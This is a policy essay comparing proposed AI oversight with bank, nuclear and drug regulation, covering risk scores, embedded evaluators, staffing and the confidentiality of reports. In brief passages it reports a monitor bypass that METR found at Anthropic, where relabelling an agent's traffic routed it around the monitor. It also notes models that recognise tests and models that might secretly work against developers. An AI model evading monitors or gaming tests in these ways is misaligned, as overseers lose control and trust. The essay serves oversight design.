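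The first layer is a warning channel through which company testers, outside researchers or government evaluators would report a dangerous ability, a sign of lost control, a security breach or a flaw such as a hidden backdoor. A government coordinator would sort the reports by severity and send each to a standing group of specialists, which would already have a plan for the first steps, such as cutting a system off from the network. The coordinator would also look for patterns, such as the same trick for defeating a model's safeguards working at two companies within one reporting period.

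This layer needs prompt reports and competent specialists, but no agreed measure of risk. The second layer does need one, because it would use three scores to set how strong a company's safeguards must be, as regulators use a bank's risk-weighted assets to set its capital requirement.

The most important score is "effective compute-at-risk", a rough measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do. Mehta multiplies the model's effective training compute by a factor for autonomy and another for reach, both between 0 and 1. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ effective operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.25, would score 5 × 10²⁵. If the company doubled the model's reach by connecting it to more systems, the score would double and the safeguards would tighten. The coordinator would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed, which suits a fast-moving technology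 better than a quarterly schedule.

The other two scores measure uncertainty. One adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, and gives more weight to independent testers with deep access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours of testing through a model's public interface count for no more than 200 hours with access to its internals. The other measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, though a model that recognises the test could score well.

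Mehta knows that banking's cycles are too slow for AI, so he would calculate the scores over a window of weeks to a few quarters. Controls would tighten immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold that the company had declared in advance. They would also tighten across the industry when capabilities surged and relax when progress slowed. Because the controls could relax, the scheme may be easier to defend politically than one that can only get stricter.

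Mehta undermines this by measuring autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leader. If every company's models became twice as autonomous together, every autonomy factor would stay the same. A model that hadn't changed while its rivals advanced would get a lower score, and could qualify for weaker safeguards although it was as dangerous as before. The index meant to detect an industry-wide surge is built mainly on these scores. Mehta adds test results and benchmark trends, which would catch some of what the scores miss, but a fixed scale would be better.

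The reach factor has a more practical weakness. In early July 2026, an honest scorer at OpenAI might have given its agents a low reach because OpenAI had built their test environment to keep them off the internet. That score would have reflected how isolated OpenAI thought the agents were. Mehta partly anticipates this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models, however well their developers isolate them, but only a small one.

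Testing hours also become outdated, but Mehta's formula has no term for age, so hours spent on a model before it gained new tools would count as much as hours spent afterwards. A regulator could fix this by discounting old hours or resetting the total after a major change. Companies would then have to repeat a lot of testing and would have a reason to call their changes minor.

Mehta considers gaming the most important structural weakness, because developers would try to improve their scores without reducing the danger. Banks did this with their own risk models, so the latest Basel standards set a floor. If a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets as $60 billion with its own models and $100 billion with the standard method, it must use at least $72.5 billion. Mehta similarly proposes that outsiders apply standard tables for autonomy and reach, and publish the result beside the company's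 own. This would limit the gap between the two estimates, but someone would first have to write tables that track real danger.

He acknowledges that the scheme might make "estimates layered on estimates" look rigorous, and that AI may change too fast for the kind of judgment bank supervisors exercise. Nobody has tried the scheme. He proposes exercises, such as a simulated theft from a developer's internal systems, to test whether it would help officials respond faster.

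The Basel rule behind the industry-wide controls was also designed for slower change. When regulators raise the extra capital requirement in response to a credit boom, they normally give banks up to a year to comply. If an AI developer had a year, the quantity that worried the regulator could grow eightfold before the deadline. An AI version of the rule would have to take effect within weeks, so companies would sometimes have to change their safeguards in the middle of a training run.

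## Who can read and test the reports

Ordering a company to change its safeguards during a training run is a technical decision, so the officials who make it have to understand the company's reports. A bank examiner who doubts a figure can recompute it from the bank's records and compare it with the same figure from other banks. She can also ask managers how they decided to accept a risk, and she may learn more from their answer than from the figure.

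An AI examiner would work in much the same way. She would rerun a developer's test, put the same question to its rivals, and ask the people who approved a model for internal use what would have changed their minds. This takes unusual skill. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found during its three weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic's monitor covered only traffic that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and routed it around the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have told California in good faith that it monitored its coding agents, and an official reading that would have had no reason to doubt it.

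METR and Redwood Research had a harder time at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, even though they are specialists and were examining a single incident. They planned two days on site and needed six. They questioned OpenAI about how it had built its datasets and asked for a fuller set of transcripts, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

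### Staff, budgets and pay

The older regulators have far more people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned between 120 and 160 examiners to the eight largest bank groups alone. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps staff continuously on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The NRC needs at least 108 resident inspectors for the 54 plants it regulates, not counting headquarters staff. In fiscal 2025 it had a budget of about $944 million and roughly 2,800 staff. The FDIC began that year with about 6,000 people and the FDA with nearly 20,000, though many FDA staff work on food, medical devices or tobacco and don't review drug trial reports.

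All of these figures predate at least some of the recent cuts. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but spare drug reviewers and inspectors. In April the FDIC planned to shrink by about a fifth. In October the Federal Reserve Board said it would cut its supervision division by about 30%, to around 350 people by the end of 2026. Most bank examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks rather than the Board, so the number of people watching each bank need not fall by as much.

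The public bodies that deal with AI are much smaller:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models that developers agree to share. For 2024, Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million, about 1% of the NRC's budget.
- The UK AI Security Institute is probably the most capable. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.
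- The EU's AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025. They include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office also promotes European AI, so only some of them could test a frontier model.
- California's emergency office mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. New York's financial regulator knows how to examine a company but has never had to test an AI model.

Outside the EU, different bodies receive the reports and test the models. American developers must file with these two state agencies, but the American and British institutes that test frontier models have no legal right to see the filings. An agreement to share staff and documents would be an inexpensive improvement that wouldn't have to wait for a new regulator.

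Uncompetitive pay makes it harder for any of these bodies to grow. Most US federal salaries, including those at the agency that houses the American centre, were capped at $195,200 in 2025. The UK institute advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, while frontier developers advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, excluding shares. Congress could make an exception for AI examiners, as it has for staff at older regulators. The federal bank regulators have set their own pay scales since 1989, and a 2016 law lets the FDA pay scientists it badly needs well above the usual cap.

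### Few firms and a levy

Defenders of supervision can reasonably argue that developers could afford it. If six developers needed 120 officials, the top of the range at the Federal Reserve's old rate, and each official cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the total would be $60 million a year, or $10 million per developer. AI developers have no equivalent of banks' standard accounts, so an AI team might have to be twice as large, but that would still cost only $20 million a year per developer. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company expects to invest at least $1 billion in outside evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year.

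Several regulators already get funding from the companies they regulate. The law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget this way, and companies pay it roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor. Banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In fiscal 2025, drug companies paid the FDA about $4.3 million to review each application that included clinical data.

A levy can give companies leverage over the regulator they fund. The FDA negotiates its drug fees with the industry every five years, and companies have used the negotiations to get commitments on how fast it will review their drugs. A national bank that dislikes its supervisor can switch to a state charter, and the supervisor then loses the bank's fees. An AI levy would be safer if the legislature fixed the formula and no developer could reduce its bill by choosing a different overseer.

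However, more funding can't quickly increase the number of examiners. Charnock and colleagues note that few people have the relevant expertise and few organisations can do this work. Developers, government institutes and non-profits all recruit from the same group, so a well-funded agency would at first take many of its staff from METR or the UK institute, and the total number of competent examiners would hardly change.

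Wills replies that supervision itself builds expertise. METR's experience supports him. The flaw it found at Anthropic was close to invisible from outside, so nobody could have prepared for it by reading published papers, and an examiner who stayed for two years would presumably find more than one who stayed for three weeks. But learning on the job is also a reason to worry about capture, because the examiner would learn much of what she knew from the staff she was examining and would become very valuable to them as a colleague.

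### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have offered a substitute in the meantime. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside assessors, usually called embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar pledge. Some outside checking is already compulsory, though neither of the following rules requires a resident team. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that law, and the EU's Code of Practice requires independent external evaluations of models.

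Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle before they start, and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Main options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees |
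| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after an event, or unannounced | Continuous presence, plus targeted investigations after incidents and major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a bare statement, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
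| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or the government | A senior employee, then the board, and the government if those fail |

This is close to what a resident inspector gets at a nuclear plant, and it is more open about publication than banking is. The proposal on access is particularly good. Evaluators would get whatever they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse and told them what it was. A pattern of refusals would also be informative.

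Access to staff is the hardest part to guarantee. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive conversations somewhere the evaluator can't see. Bank examiners face the same problem, but they can demand the records afterwards. An embedded evaluator has only the access the contract provides, and no power to stop a project.

### Accenture at Anthropic

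On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

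Choosing Accenture does more to solve the shortage of evaluators than to ensure their independence. Accenture can hire at a scale no non-profit evaluator can match. But the two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025, and according to TechInformed they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and give Claude Code to tens of thousands of its developers. Accenture therefore earns money by helping its clients use the product it is evaluating, and a finding that Claude was unsafe could cost it business even if Anthropic did not object.

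On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators that frontier developers don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those developers, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. Evaluators should also keep editorial control and have funding that would survive an unflattering report. On the published facts, Accenture doesn't meet the condition on other business. Nobody has shown that its pay depends on its findings, but Anthropic is funding the work directly, so Accenture has little assurance that the funding would continue if their relationship deteriorated.

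Anthropic concedes that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A compulsory levy would meet that aim, because a developer can't withhold a tax from an examiner who has embarrassed it. Until then, Anthropic's funding is a reasonable way to start quickly. Anthropic's choice of a large commercial partner is harder to defend, since it could have paid a firm with no Claude business to build the same capacity, though perhaps more slowly.

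METR comes much closer to the forum's conditions. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic has discussed an arrangement in which METR would cover its own costs. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, according to Tom's Guide. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement. Readers can't tell from that whether Anthropic's edits changed anything important, so it would help if evaluators published the developer's changes, or at least described them.

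### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, became public in early October 2026. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. The researchers and OpenAI give incompatible accounts of why they were dismissed.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied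 that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for getting into an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to revoke it afterwards.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR they had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it agreed with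 the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles its secrets, and it may be unable to give details without exposing more of them. But a dismissal can make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator, even if they don't know who is right. Wang and her colleagues say this has already begun.

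The Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation and call for candid conversations with staff, but they don't protect the staff. By contrast, Section 50.7 of the NRC's regulations forbids a nuclear operator to punish an employee for giving the agency information, and federal law similarly protects bank employees who report possible violations to regulators. California's protection for AI employees covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or some people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator. A small amendment could add evaluators, and developers could put the same protection in their contracts now.

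### OpenAI's first pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests.

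OpenAI says that, depending on the project, assessors get model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems. That is much more than METR had in August, and probably enough to rerun some important tests. But the pilots are short. Transluce's project lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's terms provide for six people over four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Federal Reserve had about three times as many people at each of the largest banks, with no end date.

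Assessors have even less access to people. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects the relationships to deepen.

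OpenAI's assessors can test its systems quite well but can't freely ask its staff how they reached a decision. A worried employee who saw what happened in October would have to let the company know she was talking to the assessors. Mowshowitz is right to welcome the pilots, which no law required, and to point out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI could close much of the gap by letting assessors speak to anyone in confidence.

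### Capture and its remedies

Even without bribes, an official may go easy on a company because she hopes to work there, or because after years of sharing its offices she has come to think as its staff do. Both kinds of capture are more likely in AI than in banking, because developers pay much more than governments and the field is so small that examiners will often have worked with the people they examine. Excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would leave few people to hire, so Charnock and colleagues favour disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. Auditors of American public companies must already describe in writing each year any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence.

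Rotation helps keep examiners from becoming too familiar with the developer they oversee. If an examiner needs six months to learn a developer's systems, she spends a sixth of a three-year posting as a beginner, or a tenth of a five-year one. Either seems acceptable. A new examiner is also more likely to ask about things her predecessor had stopped noticing. But she arrives knowing how a competitor trains its models, which gives developers a fair reason to object. A regulator could address this by rotating people between jobs that need less commercial detail, or by having staff who aren't stationed at the company review the resident team's findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest the second remedy for evaluators with too few staff to rotate.

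Cooling-off periods are meant to stop examiners from favoring a company they hope will hire them. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. For AI, Charnock and colleagues would also restrict work for the developer's competitors, to protect trade secrets as well as independence. AI changes so quickly that much of what an examiner knew would be out of date after a year. The wait would also deter applicants. An engineer thinking of joining the agency for two years would have to plan for a third in which no leading developer could hire her. A regulator funded by a levy could pay her for that year, which might be worth the expense to avoid losing good candidates.

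Wills lists further measures from other industries, including overlapping agencies, outside peer review, and a designated devil's advocate. Overlapping agencies look unrealistic while there are too few experts to staff even one. Peer review is more practical, and the UK institute could do it for an American regulator if both governments agreed.

Horizontal reviews may be the best value, because they check the examiners as well as the companies. If a separate team asks six developers what share of their agents' activity a person or a monitor reviews, and only one resident team has never raised the subject, that team's managers have a reason to find out why. METR has already tried a private version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered its detailed questionnaire on their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring, and disclosed information missing from their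 public documents. A regulator could run a similar survey with perhaps a dozen staff, then send its few testers to the company whose answers differed most from the others'. Comparing answers would not catch a mistake that every developer was making, so the team would still have to run some tests of its own.

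## Why the reports are kept secret

Banking, nuclear power and drug regulation have very different rules on whom an examiner may tell about a fault she finds at a company. Only the banking rules really fit the phrase "confidential reporting".

### What each regime publishes

| Regime | What the public can read | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| US banks | Call Reports, formal enforcement orders, industry-wide totals for some ratings | Examination reports, each bank's ratings, matters requiring attention, informal agreements |
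| US reactors, through the NRC | Event notices, operators' written reports, inspection reports, the colour of each plant's findings | Details of security findings |
| US reactors, through the industry's own reviewers | Very little about any one plant | Evaluations and ratings of plants |
| US drugs | Registration and results of many trials, the FDA's reviews of approved drugs, many rejection letters | The existence of an unannounced trial, manufacturing methods |

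Confidential supervisory information includes a bank's internal documents about supervisory matters as well as ratings and reports, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* (2026). To show any of it to an outsider, a bank must generally send the FDIC a written request explaining why.

The legal basis for keeping bank examination reports secret is thin. A criminal statute forbids examiners to disclose an examination, but *Are Banking Regulators Special?* (Tahyar, 2018) found no federal statute that expressly forbids anyone else to do so. The ban on disclosure by banks rests on the agencies' claim that the reports are government property.

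The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), has proposed giving up part of that claim. It would own only the copies in its possession, and banks could share findings without asking permission in six situations, such as merger talks. The comment period closed on 5 October. The OCC would also end heightened protection after 25 years, and the FDIC has proposed a similar rule, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). For now, most of the benefit would go to banks' business partners rather than the public.

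By contrast, the NRC makes all its inspection reports public and posts them online when it issues them, according to its *Inspection Reports* page. It also publishes the colour rating of each plant's most significant findings over the past four quarters. People who live near a reactor can therefore look up roughly the kind of information that depositors aren't allowed to see about their bank.

Nuclear operators also have a private channel. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of engineers to evaluate each plant about every two years. INPO shares its ratings with company executives and the industry's insurer but doesn't publish them. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sharing them. INPO is a better precedent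 for confidential AI reporting than the NRC. But the public loses little when INPO keeps its evaluations private, because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes what it finds, which nobody does for AI developers.

Much of the information in a drug's file becomes public over time. Sponsors must register most trials beyond the earliest phase on a public website and later post the results. Once the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes its reviewers' analyses with the trade secrets blacked out. The FDA's rejection letters stayed private for longer. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of them with the companies' own announcements and found that the companies had left out about 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. The FDA first released a set of letters in July 2025. That September it published 89 more, including some about drugs it hadn't approved, and said it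 would release new letters promptly.

### Preventing runs

Bank examiners worked in secret long before deposit insurance existed, when a rumour could drain a bank of its cash. Suppose a sound bank has $10 million in cash, $100 million in loans and $100 million in deposits, which leaves $10 million of capital. A false rumour leads depositors to demand $60 million at once. The bank pays out its cash and has to raise the other $50 million by selling loans quickly. If buyers pay 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell loans worth $62.5 million. It loses $12.5 million on the sale, which is more than its capital, so the run has made a sound bank insolvent.

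Some evidence supports this fear. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) studied a 1989 law that made regulators publish their formal enforcement orders against banks. According to the University of Chicago business school's summary of an earlier version, banks under an order were 36–45% more likely to fail after the law than before it, and failed nearly nine months sooner, as depositors withdrew their money.

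The law came during a wave of bank failures and also gave regulators new powers, so publicity may not be solely to blame. An early failure is also not always worse, because an insolvent bank that stays open can run up larger losses. The deposits that left also stayed in the banking system. Kleymenova and Tomy found in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* that they went mainly to nearby banks and returned after the order ended.

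Keeping examiners' findings secret did not prevent the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* recounts that the run began after the bank itself announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities and tried to raise capital. If the public had known earlier what examiners thought of the bank, the bank might have changed course in time, or the run might have started sooner.

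An AI developer has no depositors, its shareholders can't demand their money back, and a customer who cancels only stops future payments. Bad news could still do damage. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic would struggle to honour those commitments if investors or large customers lost confidence. But investors usually take longer to withdraw support than depositors do, and their leaving wouldn't make a safe model dangerous. Customers should also leave if a model is unsafe.

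A developer that lists its shares, as Anthropic is preparing to do, must also tell investors about material risks. This duty under securities law conflicts with supervisory secrecy, and banks have never fully resolved the conflict. Tahyar cites a study of 60 financial groups. Nearly all told investors they were well capitalised, but many didn't say whether the Federal Reserve considered them well managed.

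The closest AI equivalent of a bank run is probably an attack that uses a disclosed flaw. If METR had published the flaw in Anthropic's monitor before Anthropic could fix it, an intruder might have used it. Charnock and colleagues add that misaligned models could use such details too. This risk justifies secrecy until soon after the company fixes the flaw. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an AI supervisor could do the same.

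### Candour

The OCC also argues that supervision depends on frank conversation. A bank may hold back, and an examiner may soften her criticism for fear of the harm it could do, if they expect the public to read what they say.

Evidence from after 1989 partly supports this argument. Kleymenova and Tomy found that regulators' orders became more complex, contained more boilerplate, and relied more on signals that outsiders could already see. But regulators also issued more orders and intervened sooner. If publicity caused these changes, it made officials write less frankly but act more quickly, which a bank's customers might accept.

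Lawsuits also threaten candour, so American courts created the bank examination privilege. It shields examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations from an opponent in a lawsuit, according to Notice & Comment, a Yale blog on regulation. The regulator must show that a record qualifies, and the judge may read it privately to decide, according to the American Bar Association's *Ten Key Points About the Bank Examination Privilege*. The opponent can still obtain a privileged record by showing good cause. In deciding whether there is good cause, courts usually consider the record's relevance, whether the same information is available elsewhere, the seriousness of the case, the government's role in it, and whether disclosure would make officials timid.

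An AI supervisor would start without this protection. *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (I)* (Presnell on Privileges, 2022) points out that only legislatures and courts can create a privilege, so the supervisor couldn't create one by stamping "privileged" on its files. A law that sets up AI supervision should therefore specify what happens to an examiner's notes when somebody sues a developer. The banking rule is a sensible starting point because it protects the examiner's judgement without hiding the underlying facts from anyone who has been harmed.

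Candour matters at least as much in AI as in banking, because an examiner often needs to hear an engineer's doubts about a model, which no filing would contain. Publishing the reports can also hurt the company that searches its logs most thoroughly, because it will probably have the most incidents to report.

The prospect of publicity doesn't always silence a company. Anthropic and OpenAI both published long accounts of their 2026 incidents, though they chose what to include, and it is easier to be open about an incident that has ended than about a worry before a release. Secrecy rules can also discourage candour, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say this has happened there.

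### Trade secrets

Drug companies can reveal a lot about a new drug because a patent usually stops rivals from copying the molecule. AI developers depend more on keeping their methods secret. A rival that learned how a developer had trained a model to reason better could start trying the method within days, and there might be no patent to stop it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting information by recipient. Only the government would receive details of current and upcoming training runs. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive evidence of dangerous abilities, incidents, near misses and safeguards. A developer would get its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own, which should discourage free-riding.

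Information about safeguards, which rivals would see, can be hard to separate from information about capabilities, which they wouldn't. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for aligning a model counts as both a safeguard and a capability. A list of incidents raises this problem less, because a developer can usually say that an agent reached the internet without explaining how it trained the agent.

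Facts about a company's strategy can also be sensitive. If rivals learn that a developer has moved much of its computing power to internal research, they may speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing some facts after a short delay and giving figures in a normalised form. A company might report that the share of its computing power used internally has doubled since January, without revealing either share. Rivals would still see the acceleration, which is what they would react to, so for such cases Charnock and colleagues recommend a private report to the regulator.

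A confidential report still creates another copy that somebody could steal. In July 2026 the bank regulators said they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive examination data, review some of it on site, and tell banks within 72 hours if it was compromised (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). An AI supervisor could start with those rules.

### The case for publicity

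In the older industries, people at risk usually have some protection or warning. The government insures most bank deposits up to $250,000, patients must give informed consent before they join a drug trial, and a reactor's neighbours can read the NRC's notices. But Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and people harmed by the next incident may never have heard of the developer. A banking model would give such outsiders the least information, although they have the strongest claim to it.

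Publicity also lets more people look for faults. A confidential report would reach only a handful of officials. If part of it were public, academics, security researchers and rival developers could check its claims against what they had seen themselves. In banking, by contrast, most studies of whether supervision works come from researchers whose ties to a federal banking agency give them access to confidential material, according to Tarullo.

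Secrecy also protects the supervisor from criticism. Tahyar quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who in 1966 accused the banking agencies of keeping "secret evidence, secret law, and secret policy". She argues that examiners have since made general policy in private, citing restrictions on lending to heavily indebted companies, which began as secret letters to banks. Tahyar's law firm advises banks, which stand to gain if regulators have less discretion. But secrecy also hinders citizens who want stricter supervision, because they can't find out whether examiners have been strict.

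After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve released many of its normally confidential papers on the bank. The FDIC didn't do the same for the two failed banks it had supervised. Even with the Federal Reserve's papers, Tarullo often couldn't tell whether a junior supervisor had raised a valid concern and been overruled. If AI supervision is kept confidential in the same way, the public may not learn how well it works until after a disaster, and may learn only part of it then.

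### What AI laws protect and publish

California exempts developers' quarterly summaries, their incident reports, and employees' whistleblower reports from its public records law. The emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and other agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an annual report with anonymised and combined information about incidents.

Developers may redact the safety frameworks and transparency reports they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The rule is good, but the check on it is weak because developers don't have to send the full text to the state. An official reading the public version would see only what everyone else sees. New York has a similar rule on redactions.

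The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Under the Code of Practice, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore hold a detailed report on a model without the public seeing any of the report.

California's protection is narrower than the banking rule. It stops the public from requesting a developer's filing but doesn't stop the developer from publishing it, so a journalist or legislator can ask a company to release its quarterly summary and draw conclusions if it refuses. The exemption also doesn't create a privilege in court, so a judge could probably order a developer to produce its own copy in a lawsuit.

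### Full records and public summaries

Supervisors can publish part of what they find and keep the rest secret, as the NRC already does with its security reports. According to EHS Today's *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released*, the public gets a cover letter that indicates whether inspectors found a security problem at the plant, while the details stay secret. This lets neighbours know about a problem without showing attackers where the plant is vulnerable.

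*Who Can Say No?* applies a similar division to decisions inside AI companies. For each consequential decision, such as releasing a model, the supervisor would read a full record of who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened next. The public would learn that the record exists, who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and how it turned out. Only the supervisor would know who had objected, so that junior employees could object safely. The public summary would name any manager who overrode a warning.

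Anything left out of the summary would need a stated reason and a set period of confidentiality. A company could keep a record's contents confidential but could not hide that the record exists. If the same rule had applied to Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, the disclosures would have answered Tarullo's question about the bank.

The design has drawbacks. Even the existence of a record can be sensitive, since rivals who learn that a developer has decided to start a large training run will know a new model is coming. A short delay in disclosure would mostly solve this. Naming managers who override warnings is riskier, because a manager who fears being named publicly may ask staff to raise concerns orally rather than in writing. The supervisor would then have to interview staff to find unrecorded warnings.

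The supervisor should write the summary, or at least approve it, because the FDA's rejection letters suggest that a company will leave out most of the bad news if it can. The periods of secrecy should be much shorter than the OCC's 25 years. Details of a flaw might stay secret until 90 days after the company fixes it, and a training method for perhaps two years.

Combining companies' results, as California plans to do, is less useful when there are so few companies. About 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets count as well managed in the Federal Reserve's latest report (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). In a group of thirty banks, that would leave six unnamed banks that fell short. If an AI supervisor announced that five of six developers had adequate controls, reporters would try to identify the sixth, and the other five would have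 to deny that it was them. The supervisor would do better to publish a short statement about each developer by name, as the NRC does for each plant. It could report how many reportable incidents the developer had, how serious they were, whether the developer had fixed the causes, and what information was being withheld, why and until when.

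## What a regulator can do without a licence to withdraw

A developer could ignore an unflattering public statement about itself. Banks, reactor operators and drug companies take their regulators' questions more seriously, largely because they need official permission to operate or sell.

In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. The law then let a company begin sales unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin and told Merrell its application was incomplete. Each time Merrell sent more material, the 60 days began again. Kelsey was still asking questions in November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. She hadn't known about that danger, but she didn't have to prove the drug was dangerous, because Merrell couldn't sell it until it had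 satisfied her.

### Permission and the power to ask

The FDA has similar leverage over drug trials. A sponsor must generally wait 30 days after filing its plans before giving the drug to anyone. The FDA can put the trial on hold simply because the file doesn't contain enough information to judge the risks.

The NRC's power to demand answers also depends on the reactor licence. Section 50.54(f) of the NRC's regulations requires an operator to answer the agency's questions in writing and under oath, so that the agency can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC sent such a demand to every American reactor operator in March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, to find out how well their plants could withstand earthquakes and floods.

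A bank needs a charter, which is its licence to operate, and in practice it also needs federal deposit insurance. Under federal law, refusing to show its books to an examiner is grounds for putting the bank into receivership.

Whether a company needs permission to sell a product also determines who suffers from a delay. While a drug company and the FDA argue about an application, the company cannot sell the drug. If officials instead need an order against a product already in use, the company keeps its customers during the argument.

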